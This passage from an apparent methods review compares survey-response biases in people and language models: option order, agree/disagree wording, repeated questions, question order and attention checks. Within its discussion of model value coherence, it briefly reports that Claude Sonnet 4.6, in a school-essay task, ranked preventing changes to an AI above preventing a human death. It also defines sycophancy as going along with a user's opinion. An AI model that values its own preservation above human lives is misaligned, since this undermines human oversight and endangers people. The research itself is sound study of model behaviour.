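where F is the flip rate and g is the share of A among the unstable answers. If 40% of a model's answers are unstable and 60% of those land on A, the overall share of A is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 54%. Another model might have only 10% unstable answers, with 90% of them on A, and it too would choose A 54% of the time. A researcher who counted only the letters would think the models equally affected by order, although one is unstable four times as often.

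In 41 openly available models, dividing out the letter preference spread the unstable answers more evenly but removed almost none of the instability. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the instability, partly by making some answers consistently wrong. Letter preferences therefore help explain which letter a model picks when its answer is unstable, but not why the answer is unstable.

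### Uncertainty and the human pattern

People who are more confident of an opinion are less affected by how a question is put, according to earlier psychological research that Tjuatja and colleagues cite. They checked whether the same holds for models, measuring uncertainty by how widely the 50 answers to the original question were spread:

U = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i, and n is the number of options. U is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they are spread evenly. If models behaved like people, the effect of reversing the options would correlate positively with U.

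| Model | Change after reversing the options (points) | Correlation of its size with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.9 | −0.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | −0.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1 | −0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −9.8 | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | −9.3 | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| Solar | 9.7 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | 0.28 |

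Five of the nine correlations are negative, so those models reacted most to the order when their answers seemed most certain. This is evidence against the models sharing the human pattern, but the measure is flawed because a model that always answers A appears perfectly certain, and its answers change as much as possible when the options move. A strong letter preference would therefore produce a negative correlation by itself. Llama 2 13B, which had by far the largest order effect, also had the most negative correlation.

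Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring certainty without a list. They ask the model about each option on its own, compare its probabilities of answering yes and no, and scale the results to add up to 1 across the options. When Qwen3-8B was at least 99.9% certain by this measure, shuffling 20 options changed 7% of its answers. When it was less than 80% certain, shuffling changed over a third. The probability it gave its chosen letter in the full list averaged at least 93% at every level of certainty, so using that probability as the measure would have hidden the difference.

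Answers were also less stable when the choice was harder. On one set of questions, the same model's flip rate rose from about 5% with 2 options to 17% with 20. Ok and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate across their models and tests. In *Maya a1*, the basic model was right 42% of the time on questions where its answer depended on the order of the options and 79% on the others.

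Order effects in models therefore do grow with difficulty and shrink with ability, much as they do in people. But this doesn't require satisficing. Suppose content favours an option by an amount d in the model's scores, and position adds b when the option comes first and subtracts b when it comes last. With two options, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives, at a temperature of 1,

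P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

P(last) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b)))

With d = 0.22 and b = 0.63, the probabilities are 70% and 40%, as in the earlier example. If the question is easier, so that d = 2, the same push from position gives 93% and 80%. The position effect falls from 30 points to about 14, even though the model has done no more work, because a constant push changes the probabilities less when the options are further apart.

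The same argument weakens the test for people. Less educated respondents may show larger order effects on difficult questions because they are less sure of the answer, even if they try just as hard. In people, the effect also grew late in long surveys, which gives satisficing theory some further support. A model can't tire, so the nearest equivalent test would vary only how much the model reasons about survey questions it can resolve. Existing experiments either use other tasks or compare models that also differ in other ways. The one that added reasoning to the same models found more position bias in most of them.

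A 30-point order effect in a model shows that something besides the content of the options influenced its choice, so a result from a single order may misrepresent its answers. The effect doesn't show that the model skipped any work or that it has no preference. Randomizing the options, as Li does before looking for patterns across answers, is a sensible precaution whatever causes the effect.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small average effect isn't evidence of careful answering. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that moving the options switched 7.8% of items between an answer and an abstention, while the overall abstention rate in a single order was within 0.21 points of the balanced figure. Even a model that never changes its answer may be choosing the same wrong option every time.

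## Agree/disagree wording and reversed statements

To measure acquiescence, or agreement with a statement whatever it says, a researcher can write a statement and its reversal and give one to each random half of a sample. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, take an example from Schuman and Presser. One half hears that individuals are more responsible than social conditions for crime, and the other half hears the opposite. Then

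acquiescence = share agreeing with the statement − share disagreeing with the reversal

If people answered only from their opinions, the share who agree with a statement should be about equal to the share who disagree with its opposite. In the studies that Krosnick averaged for his 1999 review, 52% agreed with a statement and 42% disagreed with its opposite.

Other studies asked the same people about both a statement and its reverse. On average, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. People who agreed with one and disagreed with the other add equally to the two shares in the formula, or to neither, so they don't affect the difference. That leaves 22 − 10 = 12 points, close to the first estimate. Krosnick puts the usual effect at about 10 points.

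Disagreeing with both statements can be a careful answer, since someone may blame individuals and social conditions equally. The more people hold this view, the more the formula understates acquiescence.

Researchers can also compare a statement with a forced choice, which names the alternatives and asks people to pick one. HuffPost describes a 1974 General Social Survey experiment in which 47.0% of people asked to agree or disagree that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than women agreed. When asked whether men were better suited, women were, or both were equally suited, only 33.1% chose men. A tendency to agree may not explain the whole gap, because the second question offered "equally suited" as an option, which a hurried respondent might not have considered otherwise.

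### Politeness, deference or satisficing

Saris and colleagues list three explanations for acquiescence, each supported by some evidence. The first is that some people are polite by temperament and avoid friction. The second is that some people take the statement to be the researcher's own belief and defer to the researcher as someone of higher status. The third, from satisficing theory, is that people look first for reasons to accept what they are offered, so a respondent who stops thinking early will usually agree. The same habit favours early options in a written list.

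Recent evidence supports satisficing as at least part of the cause of acquiescence. In 2020, Seth Hill and Molly Roberts asked some Americans whether claims such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" were true, and asked others about negated versions, such as "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". They found an acquiescence effect of about 15 points. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated the experiment and found an effect of 12 points on the same commercial panel and 5 points on a second panel known for better responses.

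On the first panel, people who claimed a postgraduate degree acquiesced most, although earlier research had mostly found the opposite. The second panel showed no link between education and acquiescence. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the link on the first panel came from inattentive respondents and people who lied about their degrees. They also tested a version of the deference explanation, in which educated people half remember an old controversy and trust the researcher on the details. But self-described postgraduates on the first panel also showed a gap of nearly 25 points on a recent, famous rumour about migrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Careless answering probably accounts for much of the difference between the panels. Politeness or deference could still explain the remaining 5 points.

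Contradictory answers can also come from respondents who are trying to answer well. Saris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged whether sentences such as "6 is not an even number" were true. They made errors on 35% of the sentences containing "not" and 2% of the others. "Disagree" is also ambiguous, since a person may reject "I am generally a happy person" because she is always happy. In two Dutch surveys, Saris and colleagues found agree/disagree questions less reliable than questions with answer options written for the question, such as "constantly" to "never" for how often someone feels sad. Agree/disagree statements containing "not" were even less reliable.

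### An apparent bias towards "no"

Language models learn from text written by people, so they might be expected to acquiesce as well. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on five models with nine tasks based on legal texts, such as deciding whether a contract clause is void or whether a statement is hearsay. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun put each of 7,602 questions in five ways, which makes 38,010 variants:

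- What kind of clause is this, valid or void?
- Is this clause valid?
- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

The models had to answer in one word. In English, replacing the neutral first version of the question with "Is this clause valid?" made answers equivalent to "void" between 31% and 203% more common, depending on the model. Braun reports that "no" also became more common in four of the five models when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. He concludes that the models favour the word "no" in English, whatever it implies. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

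The conclusion depends on a doubtful comparison. Braun compares the number of noes to the "disagree" question with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question, although these noes mean "valid". Gemma 2 27B gave 1,605 noes, 292% more than its 409 "void" answers but 46% fewer than its 2,985 "valid" answers. All five models gave fewer noes than "valid" answers.

Comparing "agree" with "disagree" avoids the neutral question. A consistent model's rates of answering yes to the two questions should add up to 100%. The table gives the English results, and its last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

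| Model | Chose the first option in the neutral question | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Excess of "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −2 |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often by this measure. Braun's result may partly reflect the neutral question, which always named the same option first. If the models favoured the first option, every other wording would appear to shift their answers away from it. Braun did not vary that order, so his data can't show whether this happened.

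### A bias that depends on the model

Questions with a known answer offer a cleaner measure, because a researcher can count how often a model wrongly says "yes" and how often it wrongly says "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short problems about words like "probably" and "might". If Savir must be at the party, is it true that he will probably be there? (Yes.) If he might be there, is it true that he probably will be? (No.) They also asked each question in a negated form, such as "Is it false that", which reverses the correct answer. Their measure is

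bias = accuracy when "yes" is correct − accuracy when "no" is correct

A model that always answers "yes" has a bias of +1, and one that always answers "no" has a bias of −1. The smallest Qwen 3 model was right on 94% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and on about 10% of the others, a bias of +0.84. The smallest Gemma 4 model scored −0.66. The direction differed even between two models from the same developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.10) and Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25). Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, so the models mostly answered immediately.

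The bias tended to shrink with model size in three of the four families compared, as it should if ability matters. But satisficing isn't needed to explain this trend because, as with the order of options, a constant push towards one word has more effect when a model's probabilities for the possible answers are closer together.

Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 24% of questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 85% of those containing "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues score most of those extra yeses as errors, but note that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. In ordinary English, a "yes" to that question often means "yes, it is correct". Braun makes a similar objection to the "wouldn't you agree" wording that Tjuatja and colleagues used to test acquiescence. When a question is reversed with such wording, a model can seem to contradict itself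 when it has only answered the question in its usual sense.

### One question in twelve versions

A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve of a ban on cars in the city centre?" may support the ban, tend to affirm whatever a question proposes, favour the word "yes", or favour the first answer listed. A researcher can separate support from the other three explanations by also asking "Do you oppose the ban?" To separate those three from each other, she also has to vary the list of answers and replace "yes" and "no" with letters.

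Using each of six answer lists with both questions makes twelve versions. The table shows what a model would answer if it had only one tendency. The answer to the "approve" question comes before the slash, and the answer to the "oppose" question comes after it.

| Answers allowed, in the order listed | Supports the ban | Affirms what is asked | Prefers the word "yes" | Takes the first answer | Prefers the letter A |
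|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | yes / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | no effect |
| no, yes | yes / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | no effect |
| A for yes, B for no | A / B | A / A | no effect | A / A | A / A |
| B for no, A for yes | A / B | A / A | no effect | B / B | A / A |
| B for yes, A for no | B / A | B / B | no effect | B / B | A / A |
| A for no, B for yes | B / A | B / B | no effect | A / A | A / A |

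In the first two rows, a tendency to affirm and a preference for the word "yes" produce the same answers, so asking more yes/no questions about the ban cannot distinguish them. The lettered versions can distinguish them because they let the model affirm without writing "yes".

Suppose the model says "yes" to "approve" 80% of the time and "yes" to "oppose" 50% of the time, averaged over both orders. Its balanced support for the ban is the average of its "yes" rate for "approve" and its "no" rate for "oppose", (80 + 50) / 2 = 65%. The excess of yeses is 80 + 50 − 100 = 30 points. If the model also chooses the letters meaning "yes" 80% and 50% of the time, averaged over all four lettered lists, it tends to affirm. If it chooses them 65% and 35% of the time, the excess has disappeared and the model only preferred the word "yes".

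### Stance, position, word and verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) applies this design to 20 moral dilemmas, most of which ask whether to cause harm or break a rule for the greater good. It tests ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at various reasoning settings, over a total of 1.35 million trials. In the car ban example, the paper's "stance" is support for the ban, "position" is the effect of an answer's place in the list, "word" is the effect of the word "yes" or "no" itself, and "verdict" is the tendency to affirm. The paper writes an excess of 30 points as 0.30.

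Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it said "no" to almost everything. Most of this was a preference for the word "no" (−0.70), and the rest came from position (−0.21). When it answered with letters, its bias towards either verdict was close to zero (+0.04), though fewer than half of its sets of answers were complete because of replies in the wrong format.

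GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its yes/no answers were nearly balanced (−0.08), but when it answered with letters, it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming. A general tendency to affirm should also have produced extra yeses. Either a preference for the word "no" cancelled them, or the tendency appears only when the model has to translate its answer into a label. When Huang reversed the question by replacing all of it instead of just changing "approve" to "oppose", the pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

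Reasoning reduced the largest biases, moving Sonnet 4.5's overall figure 0.70 closer to zero, as one would expect if the model had been answering too hastily. But GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning (+0.01) and more with low (+0.19) or high reasoning (+0.11), so hasty answering can't be the general explanation.

### Agreeing with a statement and agreeing with a user

None of Huang's prompts includes the user's opinion, so a tendency to affirm is different from sycophancy, which is the tendency to go along with a user's stated opinion. The two can conflict when a user writes, "I'm against the ban. Do you approve of it?" A model that affirms what is asked says "yes", while one that sides with the user says "no". To measure sycophancy, a researcher keeps the question the same and reverses the user's opinion.

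Agreeing with a statement is harder to distinguish from agreeing with the asker's view in people than in models. According to the deference account, respondents agree with a statement because they think it is the researcher's view. Asking a model "Don't you agree?" creates the same problem, since the wording hints at what the user thinks.

### Word preferences and unconsidered answers

Sonnet 4.5's contradictory noes did not mean that it lacked a stance. If they had, the contradictions should have continued when it answered in its own words. Huang asked most of the models, including Sonnet 4.5, what they would do, without offering any options, and had two other models classify the replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. The decisions also agreed well with ratings of how acceptable each course of action was (a median correlation of 0.87).

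A model can also lack a firm stance without contradicting itself when a question is reversed. Judging by their ratings, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both without reasoning, were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas. But Sonnet had a word bias of −0.70 and GPT-5.4 mini had one of −0.03, so the reversed questions exposed a difference in how the two models use "yes" and "no".

A reversed yes/no item therefore does not carry over from people to models as a test for unconsidered answers. Among people, the larger effect on the careless panel suggests that contradictions partly reflect a lack of effort. In a model they mostly reveal preferences for words, positions or labels, and a model can pass by repeating a stock opinion that it never considered. Reversed items are still worth using because they keep researchers from mistaking these preferences for opinions. But researchers using a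 check such as Li's reverse validation can't treat a contradiction as a sign of an unconsidered answer until they have repeated the question with letters and in free text. If the model still supports both the ban and its opposite in free text, the wording of the answer options cannot be the reason.

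## Asking again and changing the question order

A person who agrees with both a statement and its reverse may be reacting to the wording, but a change of wording can't explain why someone answers an identical question differently the second time. Converse used repeated questions to argue that nonattitudes are common even on issues that politicians fight over. His data came from an American election survey in which the same people were interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. Yet the overall shares for and against hardly changed.

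### No opinion or mixed feelings

If these people had really changed their minds, the conversions in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Converse had a second reason for doubt, which Tom Smith recounts: answers four years apart were about as strongly correlated as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should build up over time. He concluded that some people had a fixed opinion and nearly everyone else answered at random. If a share s of people have fixed opinions, then

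share taking the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

For this to equal 65%, s has to be 30%, so 70% of people would be guessing. The model also predicts what happens in the third interview. Anyone who switched sides between the first two must be guessing, so half of the switchers should switch again. The 65% who did not switch are made up of the 30% with opinions and another 35% who guessed the same way twice, so about 73% of them should repeat their answer. Predictions of this kind fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, and less closely on the others.

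Critics such as Christopher Achen blamed vague questions instead, arguing that people have stable attitudes that such questions measure badly. Smith accepts that this happens but doubts that it explains everything. He also thinks Converse drew too sharp a line between having a fixed opinion and having none, because many people have weak or confused thoughts about an issue.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) reject both accounts. They argue that most people hold reasons for and against most policies, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. One teacher they interviewed wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted less because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had probably held both views at both interviews. In Krosnick's terms this looks like weak satisficing,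 since the teacher expressed a real belief each time, but after an incomplete search.

If 80% of a person's reasons favour a policy and she answers each time from one reason drawn at random, she will take the same side twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If half the population is like her and the other half leans equally far the other way, 68% of people will repeat their answer. Converse's model gives the same figure if 36% of people have fixed opinions and the rest guess. The two models also give the same predictions for three interviews: 52% of people give the same answer every time, and each of the six other patterns accounts for 8%. Their predictions differ slightly at a fourth interview, with 44% giving the same answer throughout under Converse's model and 41% under the random-reason model. A good fit of Converse's model to three interviews therefore can't show that people were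 guessing.

People's accounts of their reasons are more informative. In 1987, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask several hundred Americans about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and repeat the questions a month later. Just after answering, half the sample also said what had gone through their minds. Among people whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly split, 50% to 59% gave the same answer both times, compared with 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all pointed one way. The evenly split groups had only 7 to 11 members each, and people may have been justifying the answer they had just given. But the relationship also held, though less strongly, in the other half of the sample, who gave their thoughts before answering.

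The three accounts predict different things:

| | No attitude (Converse) | Vague questions (Achen) | Mixed reasons (Zaller and Feldman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many repeated interviews | Unstable answers have no lean | Answers vary around a fixed position | Answers vary around a stable lean |
| A clearer question | Little improvement | More stable answers | Little improvement if the same conflict remains |
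| An earlier question that raises a reason for one side | No consistent shift | A shift only if people now read the question differently | A shift towards that side, mostly among people with mixed feelings |

The last row has the clearest evidence. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Zaller and Feldman also cite a study in which earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important, but did not move other people's answers. People who consider an issue important probably have an attitude towards it. The answers given after the question about Russia may even be more considered, because that question reminded people of a principle of equal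 treatment. Tourangeau and Rasinski make a similar point about earlier questions that bring a relevant norm to mind.

### A second interview with a model

A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the previous one, so asking the identical question again only draws another answer from the same probabilities. If the model says "yes" with probability p, two draws agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

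In the earlier example, p was 73% at a temperature of 1, so two answers agree 61% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 they agree 79% of the time, and near zero they almost always agree. A researcher can therefore make a model's unstable answers almost perfectly consistent by lowering the temperature. Disagreement between draws is still informative, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same man, but agreement may mean only that the temperature was low.

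To learn from a model what a second interview would reveal about a person, a researcher has to change something that might bring other material into the model's computation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared three such changes. They asked five models questions such as which of two countries has better "vibes" or is more democratic. The question sometimes stood alone and sometimes came up while the model was working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In those tasks, the model reasoned briefly before choosing.

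For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), which is about what chance would produce at the significance level used. Asking again with a paraphrase is therefore a fairly weak test of whether answers are stable. All five models leaned more than their average towards countries of the Global South in the video script, and more towards the Global North when the question stood alone. Random answers would not shift in the same direction across models. The pattern is closer to Zaller and Feldman's account, with the task making some associations more accessible, although the models may also have adapted their answers to the user's apparent goal. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these two explanations.

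The format of the answer also matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values researchers infer from a model's short answers and from its long ones. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain themselves before choosing, and 21% to 35% of the choices differed from those the models made directly. Some of these differences may be random, since the temperature was 0.7.

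Cai and colleagues also changed the order of the questions. They had eight models answer a survey about affordable housing as American homeowners and renters, and compared the results with those of 843 real respondents. Their main measure was how much more support fell among owners than among renters when a project was an eighth of a mile away instead of two miles. On a four-point scale, the human figure was −0.285, and the closest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, had −0.242. But Qwen's figure differed by 0.367 depending on whether the questions about the nearby project came first or second. That implies roughly −0.06 in one order and −0.43 in the other, so Qwen was close to the human figure only when the two orders were averaged.

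### The QQ equality

Question order also affects people's answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. For Clinton, 50% said yes when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. For Gore, 68% said yes when he came first and 60% after Clinton. Yet the share of people who gave different answers for the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

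The QQ (quantum question) equality states that these two shares should match. For questions A and B, let

q = [yes to A, no to B + no to A, yes to B] when A comes first − [the same sum] when B comes first

The equality holds if q = 0. Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived it from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics. In the model, answering one question changes the state from which a person answers the next. The equality held closely in 72 data sets, mostly from national surveys.

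The following made-up numbers resemble the Gallup poll, with 100 people in each group:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 41 | 49 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 9 | 9 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 21 | 21 |
| No to both | 29 | 21 |
| **Different answers** | **30** | **30** |

Clinton's total rises from 50 when he comes first to 58 when he comes second, while Gore's falls from 70 to 62. The order clearly changes the totals, even though q is 0.

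This table uses no quantum mathematics. It assumes that 50% of people trust Clinton and 70% trust Gore, that the two opinions are unrelated, and that 40% of people repeat their first answer to the second question. Kang proves that the equality always holds under such repetition if people repeat themselves equally often in both orders. It would fail if only 20% repeated themselves when Gore came first, because 40 people in that group would then answer the two questions differently, instead of 30. It can also fail if people repeat a "yes" more readily than a "no".

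People who repeat an answer to save effort would therefore pass this test. But people in the human surveys don't seem to have simply repeated their answers. Repetition would shift an answer in proportion to the gap between the two questions (here 40% of 20 points, or 8 points), and the shifts in the human data were almost unrelated to the gaps.

In July 2026, Kang reported an audit of one small model, Qwen3-4B, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were versions of those with the names changed, and five were new. Kang asked the first question and recorded the model's probability of each answer. He then continued the conversation twice, once from each answer, and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives the four cells of a table like the one above. If a q within 0.02 of zero counts as a pass, 5 pairs passed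 and 13 failed.

Kang warns against reading much into either number, because the answers to 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements for a pair. When he told the model to answer as a survey respondent, 7 of the 8 pairs he tested were still saturated. The percentages in a poll reflect differences between people, and a model's near-certain answers have no comparable variation. If it always gives the same two answers in each order, q can only be 0, 1 or −1.

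One pair passed although the order effect was large. The model said "yes" to both questions 39% of the time in one order and never in the other, but it never gave the two questions different answers in either order, so the equality held as 0 = 0. Swapping the answer letters A and B also changed the results. For one pair, q was −0.56 before the swap and +0.92 after it, and for 4 of the 13 lettered pairs, the swap changed a pass to a fail. The equality doesn't carry over as a test of whether a model has considered its answers, but changing the question order is still useful for finding out whether earlier questions affect later ones.

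### Do larger models have coherent preferences?

The studies above make it doubtful that a model has opinions of its own that a survey could find. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models do have such opinions, and more so as they get larger. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled ten answers per prompt.

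They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. They also fitted a utility, or score, to each outcome, so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x scores 1 point more than y and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. These scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, including choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting. The scores also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, renamed the options or placed unrelated software text before the question.

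A lack of cycles is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any rule that gives each phrase a score produces a ranking without cycles, even "choose the longer sentence". The translations make such a crude rule unlikely, but they don't rule out a general preference for pleasant-sounding outcomes.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how models' preferences change when an outcome improves. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. On average, only 59.5% of these series rose without a reversal. The models could distinguish better versions from worse ones, since they chose the better of two versions about 97% of the time when they compared them directly.

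Their results don't support the claim that coherence grows with model size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Mini kept to the right order in 54% of series and the larger standard GPT-5.4 in 41%. Turning reasoning on raised the rate by 17 to 33 percentage points for all three GPT-5.4 models they tested, but lowered it from 80% to 71% for GLM-4.5, an open model from China.

This measure also has a weakness, because a model that never changes its choice has no reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score (80%), but its choices changed little between the worst and best versions, and it showed a significant upward trend in only 58% of series, the lowest share of any model. In the GPT-5.4 models, reasoning likewise reduced both reversals and upward trends. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from more rigid choices.

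Trhlik and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the original experiment, with 50 outcomes and the same five tasks. The broad ranking was very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Nuclear war stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. That figure overstates the instability, because each outcome was compared across ten pairs of tasks, and 22% of the individual comparisons were significant.

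The finer comparisons matter because the most striking claims about model values depend on them. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived such exchange rates by fitting the utility of N lives with a curve of the form a ln(N) + b. On this curve, raising a utility by δ multiplies the corresponding number of lives by exp(δ/a), so with a = 0.5, a shift of half a point nearly triples that number. Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler exchange rate, the ratio of two utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was about 2.5 times the lowest. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. When the question stood alone, it did so for none.

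Both groups can therefore be right about what they measured. Large models consistently rank outcomes that are very different, but when outcomes are close in value, answers from a single setting don't show a fixed preference.

### A stable attitude or a stable habit of wording

A model can give the same answer every time because it has learned a stock phrase. For example, it might call every proposed car ban "a balanced step towards greener cities". Repeating the question will never reveal this. A researcher can learn more by rewording the question without changing its meaning, and then asking about something different in mostly the same words.

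| Change to the question | A stable attitude | A habit of wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Ban cars" becomes "close the streets to private vehicles" | The answer stays the same | The answer may change, because the cue has gone |
| The ban now includes ambulances | Support falls | The answer stays the same |
| The model first reads that the city has no buses | Support falls if the model's own reasons include mobility | No consistent change |
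| The model first reads an unrelated text | Little change | Little change, unless the text contains a familiar cue |

No single row is conclusive, because a model might have learned stock replies to several versions of the ban, and a person with a firm attitude may still favour the ban when there are no buses. The second row is the most useful, since an answer that ignores ambulances can't have involved much thought about the ban's effects. The researcher should also try each version within several tasks and in several answer formats. If support for the ban appears only in school essays, it may be a preference, but one the model has only when writing them.

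Another check is whether a model's behaviour matches its answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that people's stated preferences often diverge from what they do, and that recent research finds the same in models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites a study in which models' measured preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Advice and refusals are still text, so a habit of wording might carry over to them. Such a habit would be less likely to explain the match if a model planning a city's traffic, without being asked about car bans, repeatedly chose routes and budgets that fit its stated support for a ban.

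## Attention checks

An attention check is an item with a prescribed answer, meant to show whether the respondent read the text. Survey researchers mostly use instructed answers, bogus statements and repeated items.

An instructed answer hides a command in an ordinary-looking question. In December 2025, the survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) asked 14,239 adults in seven countries where they got their news. The text told them to ignore that question and select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of eleven sources.

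A bogus statement is one that attentive people should reject, such as "All my friends are aliens" (*A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*). A repeated item is a question asked again later in the questionnaire. Lim, Song and colleagues repeated three statements and excluded anyone whose answers changed by two or more points on all three (*Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, 2025). Some researchers look for inattention in the ordinary answers instead of adding special items, as in *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026).

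### Careful people who fail and careless people who pass

Only about 61% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents passed the attention check, with rates from 47.4% in India to 71.5% in South Africa. Yet the main results barely changed when the analysis included only respondents who had passed. Either inattention had little effect on the results, or the check was a poor measure of attention to the other questions.

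People can fail an attention check even when they read it carefully. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites a study in which some people read such items aloud and still gave the unexpected answer. Careless people can also pass by luck. In *More than just noise*, one item told 1,112 participants to choose "Neutral". Of the 126 who didn't, 122 chose "Agree" or "Strongly Agree", which suggests that they agreed without reading. Someone who instead marked the midpoint of every scale without reading would have passed.

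Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, nevertheless recommend such checks, which they call screeners. They put four in a 2011 online survey, disguised as questions about favourite colours, current feelings, websites and political interest. The colour question told people to select red and green whatever their favourites were. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, report that 69% passed the website check, 73% passed the political interest check and 81% passed each of the other two. Correlations between the checks ranged from 0.41 to 0.47. If all four had measured attention perfectly, and people's attention had stayed the same throughout, the same people would have passed every check and the correlations would have been 1.

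Nakamura and Imai therefore treat each check as an error-prone measure of attention, which can't be observed directly. Three checks are enough to estimate the share of attentive people and, for each check, the pass rates of attentive and inattentive people. These are seven unknowns, and three checks provide seven independent numbers, because they produce eight possible patterns of passes and failures whose shares add up to 100%. The method assumes that attentive people pass each check more often than inattentive people, and that only attention and known characteristics such as age link a person's results on different checks. The second assumption fails if, for example, some attentive people misunderstand the type of question used in the checks.

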